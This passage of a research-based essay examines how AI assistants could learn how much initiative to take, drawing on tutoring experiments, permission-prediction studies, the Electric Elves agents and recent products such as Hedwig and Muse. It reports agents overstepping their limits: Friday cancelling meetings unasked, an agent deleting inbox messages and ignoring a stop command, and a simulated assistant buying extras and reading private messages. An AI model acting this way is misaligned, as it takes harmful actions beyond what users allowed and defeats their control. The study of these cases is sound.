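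Randomising prompts throughout a trial lets researchers see whether their effect wears off. Suppose people take 320 steps after a prompt and 250 without one in the first week, but 255 and 250 in the sixth. The prompts have almost stopped working, even if people still tap on them as often as before. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a longer trial, HeartSteps II, which randomises two kinds of suggestion for a year, so researchers can track how the immediate effect changes. But everyone in the trial gets the app, so it can't show whether a year of prompts makes people more active overall than a year without them. That would take a separate control group, as in Facebook's experiment.

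Researchers also have to decide what to do about people who ignore the app. The reanalysis of the first trial left out participants who had never interacted with the app, reducing the sample from 37 to 27. This may be reasonable for comparing statistical methods, but for an assistant learning how much initiative users want, it could remove the people who found its prompts least welcome.

### What an assistant could adopt

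When an email implies a meeting, an assistant could likewise withhold its suggestion at random and record whether Ruth sends an invitation anyway, and how soon. If she sends invitations just as often and just as quickly without suggestions, the suggestions aren't helping much, even if she accepts most of them.

Measuring the effect of suggestions on one person would be slow. Suppose Ruth sends an invitation the same day for 90% of meeting emails when the assistant suggests it and 80% when it doesn't. To measure the difference to within ten percentage points, the assistant would need about 190 emails, even if it withheld half of its suggestions. At three such emails a week, this would take more than a year. A company could measure the average effect across its users in days and leave each assistant to learn how its own user differs.

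An raises the harder problem that general assistants have no agreed outcome to learn from. Visits would be a poor substitute, because an assistant that handles Ruth's invitations well may give her fewer reasons to open it. Surveys are a better candidate. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues already ask some users about randomly chosen items, such as whether a post was worth their time. An assistant could ask after one intervention in 50 whether it was worth the interruption. Several platforms also train models to predict the survey answers, but these predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so the model explained roughly 4% of the variation. Such predictions may help a company compare two designs, but they are little help in judging whether Ruth wants a particular draft.

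LinkedIn's penalty for each notification would also be useful if it varied from person to person. Ruth's assistant could apply a larger penalty to interruptions than Omar's does. To set the starting penalty, the company could keep a random group of users at a lower initiative level for a year, then compare how many of them switched the assistant off with how many other users did. A single user's assistant could not run this experiment alone.

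The choice between sending and holding applies less well to assistants. LinkedIn can put a work anniversary back in the queue and reconsider it a few hours later with little harm. If Ruth's assistant holds a reply about Thursday's meeting until Friday, the reply is too late. A wrong invitation would also do her more harm than an unwanted notification. LinkedIn's ordinary training method overestimated what extra notifications would achieve, and the company found this out by sending nearly 8% too many to a test group. An assistant that learns from records of past actions could make the same error about sending invitations or paying invoices. For actions that rarely appear in those records, it should trust its estimates less and ask first.

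## Tutoring experiments on when to give and withhold help

Tutoring programs have an agreed outcome to learn from, which general assistants lack. Students can take a later test without help, and their scores show how the help affected their learning, whether or not they asked for it, used it or liked it. Researchers can therefore use tutoring experiments to check whether the help people accept is good for them, which they can't do in most studies of assistants.

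A hint gets a student past the step she is stuck on, but it replaces some of the practice that would have taught her to do it herself. Withholding the hint may frustrate her and waste her time. In 2007, the education researchers Ken Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this trade-off the assistance dilemma. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a short summary of the idea, argues that the best amount of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on how much the student already knows.

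### How a tutor decides how much help to give

Many tutoring programs estimate what each student knows. In knowledge tracing, a common method, the program keeps a probability for each skill and updates it after every answer. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Mia, a student, knows a certain rule of logic. If she knows it, she applies it correctly 90% of the time. If she doesn't, she guesses right 20% of the time. A correct answer raises the estimate to

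(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75%.

If Mia had received a hint that lets 80% of students who don't know the rule get the step right, the same correct answer would raise the estimate only to 43%. A tutor that doesn't account for its hints will therefore overestimate what she knows.

The tutor can respond to the estimate by staying silent, giving a hint or showing a worked example (a complete sample solution). *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020) describes two earlier studies in which intermediate help worked best. In a chemistry tutor, students learned more with moderate help than with worked examples or no help. In a programming tutor, they learned most from hints that gave them about a 50% chance of success. If Mia would succeed 20% of the time alone, 50% with a short hint and 95% with a nearly complete solution, the programming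 tutor would give her the short hint, whereas an assistant trying to get the task done would give her the nearly complete solution.

### Too many hints and too few

Many tutoring programs give a series of increasingly detailed hints, and the last one contains the answer. Some students click through the hints as fast as they can to reach it, which researchers call hint abuse, or gaming the system. An assistant that learned from whether users accept its help would rate such a student as an ideal user, because she asks for every hint, uses the last one and finishes every problem.

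In one study of a maths tutor, students who requested more hints scored lower on a state test, according to *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (Maniktala, Chi and Barnes, 2022). Weaker students need more hints, so this doesn't show that the hints did harm.

Other students avoid help they need. Offering it unasked may not solve the problem, because students often ignore unrequested hints. *Avoiding Help Avoidance* (2020) tested a new display that showed these hints as partly worked steps, and students went without needed help significantly less often. So the share of hints people use depends partly on how they are displayed, as with the notes in Ruth's side panel. Another approach is to teach students to manage their own learning, including when to ask for help. *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems*,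 by Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, reviews classroom experiments on this approach.

### Predicting unproductive steps

The 2020 and 2022 studies by Maniktala and her colleagues used Deep Thought, a program in which university students practise writing logic proofs. A proof can take many correct routes, so the program has to detect when a student isn't making progress, rather than simply offer help whenever she makes a mistake.

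To do this, Deep Thought gives a value to every position that earlier students reached. The shortest possible finished proof is worth 100 points, and longer ones are worth less. In one problem, proofs of four, five and eight steps are worth 100, 95 and 80. The value of an unfinished position depends on where earlier students went from there. If 70% of them moved to a position worth 90 and 30% to one worth 40, it is worth about 75, before small deductions for each step and for delay. The program calculates these values from the records of 796 students, using a method from reinforcement learning. A step counts as efficient if it leaves the student in a position worth at least as much as her starting position in the problem.

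The program then combines efficiency with speed. It classifies a step as long if it takes more time than 75% of earlier students' steps on that problem.

| Step | Quick | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | No help needed | No help needed |
| Inefficient, after an efficient step | No help needed (a reasonable guess) | Help needed |
| Inefficient, after another quick inefficient step | Help needed | Help needed |

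These labels are available only after the step is over. To offer help in time, Maniktala and colleagues trained a model on data from 437 students to predict at the start of each step whether it would be unproductive. When the model predicted that it would be, Deep Thought showed a statement that the student could usefully derive next, but not how to derive it.

They tested this with 123 students who used the program for homework. Everyone could request hints during 15 practice problems, but one group also got hints without asking. The students then solved five harder problems without hints. The table gives averages for the 111 who finished.

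| Measure | With unrequested hints | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested hints received | 28 | 0 |
| Hints requested | 6 | 14 |
| Share of all hints used | 89% | 90% |
| Time on the later test | 18 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Efficiency of proofs on the later test (0 to 1) | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Rules applied correctly on the later test | 71% | 68% |

The difference in time is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on efficiency is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.04 suggests, because that value seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. About 15% of the comparison group dropped out, compared with 6% of the group that received unrequested hints. If the dropouts were mostly struggling students, the comparison group's results look better than they should, and the true benefit of the hints is larger than measured.

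The comparison group also shows how often the model raised false alarms, which an assistant in ordinary use can't easily find out. The model ran for these students too, but the program didn't act on its predictions. They got no hint at 2,018 of the steps it flagged, and 1,257 of those, or 62%, turned out to be unproductive. That precision would be high enough for Omar but not for Ruth.

### Misled by its own hints

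The model missed steps where students needed help more often in the group that got unrequested hints (12.5% of all steps) than in the other group (5.6%). Maniktala and colleagues think this happened because students who followed the hints looked like experts, so the model predicted they would manage the next step alone. An assistant could make the same mistake if it judged Ruth's skill from documents it had helped write.

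The 2022 version corrected for this by giving half credit for progress made with a hint. If a hinted step took a student from a position worth 81 to one worth 87, the model counted the new position as 84. Maniktala and colleagues chose half because the hint showed what to derive but not how. Earlier research on a reading tutor also suggested that a student who succeeds with help is about half as likely to have known the material already.

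They tested the new version with 84 students and analysed results from 73. Students who got unrequested hints spent 64 minutes on the practice problems, compared with 90 for the others. On the later test, they applied 76% of rules correctly, compared with 71%, but they took about as long as the other group (31 minutes and 30) and their proofs were not significantly shorter. It is hard to say why the first study's faster test times didn't reappear, because the two studies measured time differently and Covid-19 interrupted the second. Together, the studies suggest that these hints saved practice time without harming later performance, and probably improved it somewhat.

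Neither study shows that the timing of hints mattered, because neither had a group that got equally many hints at random moments. In earlier semesters, some students had received hints at random on roughly a third or more of their steps. Among them, students who got more hints took longer on the later test, with a correlation of 0.49. In the 2020 experiment, where the model chose when to give hints, the correlation was close to zero. This would fit with badly timed hints doing harm, but the pattern could also have arisen because slower students took more steps and so got more random hints.

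### Beginners and more advanced students

Education researchers call it "expertise reversal" when help that suits beginners holds back people who know more. Deep Thought provides weak evidence of this. In an earlier experiment, unrequested hints improved later results for students who started with little knowledge. Among students who started with more, those who used more of the hints tended to do worse on the later test, but the correlation was not statistically significant.

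If the effect is real, an assistant that helps someone learn should do less as the person improves. The assistant may not be able to work out when to stop from whether the person accepts its help. Mia might use a hint in her tenth week as readily as in her first, because using it is still easier than working out the step.

### Learning the whole policy from test scores

The model in Deep Thought predicts when a student will have trouble, but not which response would teach the student most. In principle, a tutor could use reinforcement learning, with the student's later test score as the reward, to learn when to stay silent, give a hint or show a worked example.

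The main difficulty is that each student provides only one test result. In the 2020 experiment, 111 students took about 14,000 practice steps, and the tutor could give or withhold a hint at each one. A tutor learning only from the final scores would have 111 rewards to divide among 14,000 decisions. Deep Thought's values for positions in a proof are easier to learn because students pass through many positions in every problem. However, the program assumes that shorter proofs mean better learning. The researchers checked this assumption on earlier data and found that students who took more unproductive steps in practice wrote less efficient proofs on the later test, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.36).

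### GPT-4 tutors in a high school

A randomised experiment with chatbots shows much more clearly how far performance with help can differ from learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students access to maths tutors based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in a journal in 2025, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

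The experiment took place at a school in Turkey in autumn 2023 and consisted of four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions during practice:

- **Books and notes only.** These students had no laptops.
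- **GPT Base.** This chatbot worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Its instructions were to help the student solve the problem.
- **GPT Tutor.** Its instructions included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. They also told it to give hints and never the full answer.

The table shows average scores out of 100, adjusted for students' earlier grades and other differences.

| Condition | Practice | Exam without help |
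|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% lower on the exam than those who had only books. The 95% confidence interval for that loss runs from about 3% to 30%, so GPT Base probably did some harm, but the amount is uncertain. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made almost no difference to exam scores.

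Wrong answers from the chatbot don't seem to explain the harm. GPT Base solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. When it made reasoning errors, students did worse on that practice problem but showed no sign of doing worse on the matching exam problem. If they had been learning wrong methods, the errors should have carried over to the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", so the copying was a new form of hint abuse. A more accurate chatbot would make copying even more rewarding during practice.

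Students also misjudged the effect. Those who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better. Asking these students whether the help was worthwhile would not have revealed the harm, even though this kind of question is one of the more promising ways to evaluate an assistant.

The experiment has limits as evidence about initiative. Both chatbots waited for students to ask, so the experiment tested how much help to give, not whether to offer it unasked. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had both the teachers' solutions and an instruction to withhold them, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The exam came straight after practice, so it measured only what students had learned that day.

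### When AI help does improve learning

Later results are mixed. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report the two harms in their paper's title, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, and contrast current AI systems with a good mentor, who puts a person's growth ahead of immediate results.

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, with or without ordinary AI tools. According to a later version of the paper, they then took tests without help, immediately and a week later. Access to AI raised scores by 0.25 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 60th percentile, and the gain was still there after a week.

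The two experiments' results may differ because the AI replaced different work. In the Turkish school, it solved the problems, which was the skill the exam tested. Contractor and Reyes attribute part of the gain in their experiment to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information. Their tests covered the topic, so the writing that the AI took over mattered less for the score.

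Hints can also work well when a language model writes them. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive ChatGPT's hints, human tutors' hints or no help with maths problems. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, although the two hint groups did not differ significantly. A tutor can also adapt the problems. A news report, gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations*, describes a randomised trial in which a tutor that personalised problems raised final test scores by 0.15 standard deviations.

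### Users who just want the task done

An assistant that learned only from whether users accepted its help would probably learn to give complete answers, as GPT Base did. Similarly, a notification system rewarded for visits learns to get visits.

But a tutor can withhold answers because its students are there to learn. Ruth isn't taking a course. Suppose she needs a spreadsheet formula, and the assistant can save her ten minutes by writing it. If she wrote it herself, the practice would save her two minutes on each similar formula she later wrote without help. Counting only time, she should write it herself if

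number of later formulas written without help × 2 minutes > 10 minutes,

which means more than five. If the assistant will write all her formulas from now on, that number is zero, and withholding help would only cost her ten minutes.

Her acceptance reflects the ten minutes but is weak evidence of whether she wants to learn this kind of task or just have it done, so the assistant would do better to ask. Her answer may vary between tasks, and some people will want to learn nearly everything, like one of the personas in Coco's benchmark.

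Someone who doesn't want to learn a task may still need to stay good enough at it to check the assistant's work. Bastani and colleagues give the example of autopilot, which the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use less so that they could still fly when it failed. If Ruth is responsible for catching wrong invoices, she needs enough practice to recognise them, even if she would be happy never to prepare an invoice again.

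## Whether a learned preference carries over to other tasks and higher stakes

An assistant learns most about the tasks that come up most often. After a month of meeting emails, Omar's assistant may have good evidence that he likes it to change his calendar without asking, but in that time he may have paid only two invoices and deleted no files.

Before acting alone on one of those rarer tasks, the assistant needs to know how likely Omar is to welcome the action and how much harm a mistake would do. His reactions to calendar changes are some evidence of whether he would welcome help elsewhere, but not of how much a wrong payment would harm him.

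### Three models of transfer

There are three simple ways to predict Omar's reaction to a task the assistant hasn't tried:

- **One global trait.** Each person has a general willingness to let an assistant act, which raises or lowers their acceptance of every kind of help equally.
- **Separate preferences.** Calendar reactions reveal nothing about email, so the assistant starts from other people's average for email.
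- **A shared trait with departures.** Part of the difference between Omar and other people carries over, and the rest is specific to each task.

Suppose Omar welcomes 90% of unrequested calendar changes and his colleagues welcome 60% on average, a difference of 30 points. In the last row of the table, half of that difference carries over.

| Model | Sending emails (colleagues' average 40%) | Deleting files (average 15%) |
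|---|---|---|
| One global trait | 70% | 45% |
| Separate preferences | 40% | 15% |
| Shared trait with departures | 55% | 30% |

With Omar's usual threshold of 50%, the choice of model determines whether the assistant sends emails for him. If a wrong deletion does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold for deleting files is 90%, and the choice of model doesn't affect whether the assistant deletes them.

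Calendar data are also a weak substitute for email data. If people's rates for each task have a standard deviation of 20 points and half of any difference carries over, knowing Omar's calendar rate exactly would reduce the uncertainty about his email rate only from 20 points to about 17.

### How well earlier permissions predict later ones

The closest evidence on these models comes from research on which data people let software use. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the US to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with a particular tool, in areas such as travel, health and finance. They could answer "always" or "never", or they could say yes or no for now and request to be asked again.

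Many people were fairly consistent across areas. The standard deviation in the share of requests they allowed in each area was below 10 points for 46% of participants and below 20 for 73%. Others were much less consistent. One participant generally allowed sharing for smart-home devices, travel and health but refused it for social life, finance and shopping. The researchers' model predicted this person's answers correctly 49% of the time, compared with 98% for someone who answered almost the same way in every area.

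People's choices also depended on the task. They chose "always" for 56% of requests about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance. Choices varied even within travel, where people chose "always" for 44% of calendar requests and 18% of requests for files in cloud storage, which included passport scans. This pattern is consistent with each person having a general preference that they depart from on some tasks, as long as some people can depart from theirs much more than others.

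The prediction model combined a language model, which received the person's earlier answers, with a recommender system that identified people who had answered similarly. Its accuracy depended heavily on how many earlier questions it could use.

| Earlier questions from the same person | Accuracy | Refusals wrongly predicted as permission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
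| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

People gave permission in 69% of the test cases, so always predicting "yes" would have been slightly more accurate than the model without personal history, but it would have meant sharing everything people wanted to withhold. A few personal answers were therefore more useful for prediction than all the model's information about someone's age, education and attitude to privacy.

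The model did worst on sensitive items. It was always right about fitness goals and hobbies, but only 59% accurate on payment details and 62% on personal identification numbers. Most of these errors were refusals. For payment details, the model refused 88% of the requests that people would have allowed. Refusing is the safer mistake, but it means the model could rarely spare users a decision about payments. When Wu and colleagues kept only the model's most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered just 26% of requests.

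The test was easier than the task Omar's assistant faces. It held back individual questions rather than whole areas, so the model could often predict an answer about finance from other answers about finance. It also scored only "always" and "never" answers. It left out the answers that asked the assistant to check again next time, which made up more than half of the total and come closest to a preference about initiative.

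In an earlier study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) followed 131 Android users for an average of 32 days. About once a day, each user's own phone asked whether they would have allowed something an app had just done, such as reading their location. They said they would have refused in 60% of cases.

Just over half of the users refused either fewer than 10% or more than 90% of requests. The global-trait model works well for these users, whom the researchers call Defaulters. The others, called Contextuals, also considered the circumstances, such as whether they could see that the app was running.

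| Method | Accuracy for Defaulters | Accuracy for Contextuals |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once for each app and type of data, then repeat the answer | 93% | 64% |
| Predict from other people's answers only | 86% | 56% |

A model that started from other people's data and then asked each new user 12 questions reached a median accuracy of 96.8%. That median overstates its accuracy for the Contextuals. The model made 43% fewer errors for them than asking once did, but that would still leave about one decision in five wrong.

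An assistant could use a person's first dozen or so answers to estimate how much their preferences vary, and then decide how far to generalise from those answers. Wijesekera and colleagues found that their model's confidence helped with this. After 12 questions, the model was unsure about at least one decision for only ten users, and its median accuracy was 60% for those ten and 98% for everyone else.

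### The Electric Elves

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes in an office do far more harm than others. A research group at the University of Southern California found this when it used learning assistants around 2000. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the system, called Electric Elves. Each member of the group had a software agent named Friday that could delay or cancel meetings, volunteer its user to give a presentation, and order lunch.

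The first version of Friday learned its initiative level directly from feedback. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees, which are sets of simple tests learned from examples. One tree chose the action, and the other chose whether Friday should act alone or leave the decision to the user. The Calendar Apprentice had used the same learning method successfully, and early tests with Friday were promising.

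Problems began when Friday left a decision to someone who didn't reply. It waited indefinitely while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore added a time limit, so that Friday acted alone after five minutes without an answer. The agents then made several serious mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
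- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- Another Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, after generalising from a few examples and then reaching the time limit.

The decision trees had learned what users usually chose, but not how much harm a wrong choice would do, so Friday treated cancelling on the director like any other cancellation with similar recorded facts. The time limit made this worse because it applied to decisions that Friday had learned to leave to its user. If the user didn't reply in time, Friday acted anyway. The repeated delays, by contrast, each followed a correctly learned rule that ignored the nuisance to everyone else. Scerri and colleagues think decision trees might have learned to handle all this, but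 only with a very large amount of training data.

Their solution was to plan a sequence of steps instead of making a single choice between acting and asking. Friday might ask its user, wait a while, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes to gain time, ask again, and decide alone only if there was still no answer. The value of a decision reached this way is

value = expected quality of the decision − cost of waiting − cost of any postponement.

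The expected quality accounts for how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Friday averages the value over the times at which the user might reply. The table gives the values the researchers calculated for a small meeting in which the user plays an active part.

| Plan | User in the office | User away from the department |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone at once | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | −277 | About −60 million |
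| Ask, then decide alone if there is no answer | 41.9 | 31.4 |
| Ask, postpone, then decide alone | 42.1 | 28.0 |

The value is hugely negative because the model's penalty for keeping people waiting grows exponentially. Postponing is slightly better when the user is in the office and worse when the user is away, so no single plan suits both situations. For each meeting, Friday used a standard planning method called a Markov decision process to compute the best next step in each of 2,800 possible situations. The designers limited postponements to three per meeting, and users could add their own prohibitions, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime.

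Ten people used this version heavily from June to December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, Friday made at least half of the postponements without asking. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four earlier mistakes happened again, and that the remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

The users included the system's designers, and the researchers didn't run the old and new versions side by side. Still, Friday became safer because people told it how harmful a wrong cancellation was and it took that harm into account when planning, not because it had become better at learning from feedback how harmful mistakes were.

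### Hedwig's fixed rules and learned policy

Hedwig, a more recent coding agent, keeps fixed limits separate from what it learns. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, built it after surveying 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 of whom wanted the agent to check in at key milestones. Hedwig uses a developer's input in three ways:

1. **Hard constraints.** A developer can forbid changes to a certain folder, for example. The surrounding program then blocks any such change, whatever the language model proposes.
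2. **Written guidance.** Hedwig saves corrections and instructions as short notes and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt for later tasks. A note might tell it to check in only about changes that affect security or other programs.
3. **A learned policy.** Approvals and refusals train a small statistical model, which scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 using 13 features, including the size and type of the change and earlier refusals of similar actions. In a demonstration, Hedwig went ahead silently above 0.90, went ahead but flagged the action for later review between 0.20 and 0.90, and asked first below 0.20.

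Hedwig applies a developer's attitude to a risky type of change throughout a project, but repeated approvals for one file make it ask less often about that file. It learns separately for each project, so the learned policy doesn't carry over between projects.

There is little evidence yet that learned preferences carry over. The test of Hedwig used two invented developers, each with 20 invented decisions that the researchers replayed three times. Hedwig then made 11 changes for each developer. With the cautious developer's history, it asked about six of them, including all four that an AI judge marked as needing approval. With the permissive developer's history, it asked about four, although the judge marked none as needing approval. Anthropic's Claude Code, with the same preferences written in an instruction file, asked the cautious developer about only two of the four changes marked as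 needing approval and never asked the permissive one.

Hedwig's behaviour therefore differed by two questions between the two histories, in a single run. Oddly, by the paper's definitions, the cautious developer's refusals made the model's weight on risky changes slightly more favourable to letting them through, and the permissive developer's approvals did the opposite. Other weights may have compensated, or the paper may have a sign reversed.

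The evidence that Hedwig learns over time comes from a scripted two-session demonstration. Hedwig checked in four times in the first session and three times in the second, because a note from the first had already settled a design question. Both sessions and the two test tasks dealt with the same small feature, so they don't show whether the lessons would carry over to a different kind of work. Shukla and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative and plan a study with real developers.

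### Why rare, costly cases are the hardest

In the earlier invoice example, the assistant had to be about 98% sure before paying without asking. Suppose Omar approves every payment it proposes. The assistant would need about 149 approvals in a row to be 95% confident that he would refuse fewer than 2% of them. At two payments a month, that would take more than six years. If a wrong payment did 1,000 times as much harm as a right one did good, the assistant would need about 3,000 approvals.

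Other people's data fill this gap less well than they do for everyday tasks, because people disagree most about sensitive matters. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study were almost evenly split over sharing account credentials, but nearly all agreed about whether to share their music history.

Researchers also have little data on rare cases. Wijesekera and colleagues deliberately asked more often about frequent requests, because those would prompt users most often and tire them most. More than half of their 4,224 questions were about Wi-Fi information, and only about 56 were about call logs or browsing history. Their high overall accuracy is therefore mostly evidence about common requests.

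The assistant also cannot pay doubtful invoices just to see how Omar reacts. Feedback on a bad payment may arrive months later, when an auditor finds it, and by then the assistant has counted the approval as a success.

Even 149 approvals would be evidence only about payments like those Omar had already seen. A dangerous payment is likely to be unusual, such as an invoice from a familiar supplier with a new bank account. The assistant could easily treat it as routine, much as Friday did with the director's meeting.

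### Limits based on reversibility and harm

If feedback can't teach an assistant when to take serious risks, its designers could limit how far feedback can raise its initiative level. Learned preferences would move the level up and down only below a ceiling, which would depend on how harmful an action could be and whether anyone could undo it. For Omar, the ceilings might look like this:

| Action | Can it be undone? | Highest level that learning alone could reach |
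|---|---|---|
| Adding a private calendar entry | Easily | Act and report |
| Moving a shared meeting | Partly, since others may have changed their plans | Act, but only once per meeting |
| Deleting a file | Only while a copy exists | Act if there is a copy, otherwise ask |
| Emailing a client | No | Draft |
| Paying an invoice | Slowly, if at all | Draft |

Researchers studying phone permissions have made similar distinctions. According to an analysis cited in *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Android could grant most permissions automatically and needed to prompt users at the time of use for only 16%. The paper also cites work suggesting that, for reversible or low-risk requests, a record that users can check later could replace the prompt. In a study by Salerno and colleagues, software practitioners were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access, but more reluctant about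 destructive actions, sensitive data and anything outside the task they had assigned.

To apply such ceilings, the assistant must recognise what an action does, even with an unfamiliar tool. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, sorts tools by consequences such as spending money, sending information, deleting something or reading private data, and lets users write a rule for each. In a test on 100 unfamiliar tools, a language model that read only their descriptions agreed with human reviewers about the main action for 90% of the tools and about the full set of actions for 69%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so ordinary ones may be easier. But if the assistant mistakes a tool that deletes files for one that only reads them, it will apply the wrong ceiling. The model also classifies tools rather than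 individual requests, so payments of $5 and $50,000 get the same label.

Reversibility is hard to judge, because software can restore a cancelled meeting in a second but can't bring back the people who have already gone home. Small reversible actions can also add up, as the 50 postponements did, so some ceilings need to limit how often the assistant acts. Ceilings can also be too strict. If Omar would happily let the assistant pay the same $12 subscription every month, a ban on all automatic payments wastes his time. The designers could avoid this by using narrower categories, such as small payments to suppliers he has already approved, or he could raise the ceiling himself.

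Nobody has tested this proposal properly. The Electric Elves' cap on postponements and its users' prohibitions are an early example, but they were only part of a larger redesign. Hedwig has hard constraints but doesn't yet take into account whether a change can be reversed. The main argument for ceilings is the arithmetic above, since a ceiling doesn't require the assistant to learn from years of payments that Omar hasn't made.

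Below the ceiling, an assistant can reasonably carry over caution more readily than initiative. If Ruth dislikes unrequested calendar changes, the assistant could also ask before changing her travel bookings, and she loses a few seconds whenever the guess is wrong. If Omar likes unrequested calendar changes, the assistant could start by asking about his bookings instead of staying silent, and make changes without asking only after he has reacted to several of those questions.

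## Settings chosen by the user compared with levels inferred by the system

Omar could also set those ceilings and the rest of his initiative level himself, instead of leaving an assistant to infer them from his reactions. Products and prototypes give users control in roughly five ways.

| Form of control | What Ruth might have | How she changes it |
|---|---|---|
| One setting for everything | "Proactivity: medium" | Moves the slider |
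| Rules for kinds of action | Calendar changes: allow. Emails: ask. Payments: never | Edits a rule |
| Instructions in plain language | "Don't suggest meetings while I'm working on the budget" | Rewrites the instruction |
| Memories the assistant stores | "Ruth prefers to write to clients herself" | Corrects or deletes the entry |
| Levels inferred silently | An internal estimate that she accepts 40% of drafts | Reacts differently and waits |

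Initiative settings can control different things in different products. In Snippbot, a small agent project, the setting limits how often the agent sends insights. A "Balanced" agent sends at most three a day, at least an hour apart, and an "Eager" one sends up to five. OpenMotoko, another small project, has a help page called *Proactive Agent* (unrelated to the 2024 paper of that name), which describes an "autonomy dial" for permissions. At its lowest level, the user has to approve every action. A user who wants plenty of suggestions but no unapproved actions would need both kinds of setting.

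A separate program can enforce a rule by checking each action and blocking any that break it, but an instruction usually works only if the language model follows it. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and kept going when she told it to stop. Rules can also fail if the program misjudges what a tool does. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked got through.

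### Personal assistants in late 2026

Meta's Muse, an agent that can shop, book travel and send emails, combines several of these forms. Meta launched it in the US on 8 September. In October, Mark Zuckerberg reported 10 million users after a little over 40 days, according to *AI个人助理应该多主动？* ("How proactive should AI personal assistants be?") (王, 2026).

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an AI agent whose users choose which apps it connects to and whether, for example, it can only read their email or also send it. Muse asks them before sensitive actions such as purchases, shows a record of everything it has done and plans to do, and forgets specific things on request. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that a permission can cover a single task, service, transaction or period of time. A separate program called Sentinel allows each action, blocks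 it or sends it to the user. Lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised can go ahead, partly because Meta's executives worry that people who must approve every small action will do so by reflex.

These controls cover what Muse may do. Users can also adjust how proactive it is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. Meta writes that Muse learns from conversations, but doesn't say in its announcement whether Muse will make fewer suggestions to someone who keeps ignoring them.

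Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, thinks Muse and Dots, a rival assistant from OpenAI, both strike a good balance between helping and annoying people. This is one early tester's impression, and it doesn't show whether either assistant adjusts to its user. He also praises Instinct, a startup's assistant, for messaging new users from the start to show them what it can do, which is the opposite of a cautious default.

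Tech Times (2026) reported that a test version of the Google app contained an unreleased Gemini feature called Proactive Assistance. Users would choose during setup which apps it could draw on, but Google hadn't confirmed the feature. Saner.AI is a smaller product whose help page, *Proactive AI on Saner.AI*, tells users to set a schedule for proactive updates and explains that the assistant's proactivity depends on how they configure it. Meta and Saner.AI describe their settings much more clearly than any learning from feedback.

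### Yan's test of rules that users write themselves

Rules seem like the strongest form of control, because the user decides in advance and a program enforces the decision. In August 2026, Yan tested them with 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each participant supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, which included a trip to the airport. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were needed for the user's request, such as booking a $35 ride. In the other seven, which Yan calls overreach, the assistant went beyond the request by trying to phone the airport, buy travel insurance, buy a lounge pass, delete an old timesheet, post publicly about the trip, read the user's bank transactions, and read their private messages.

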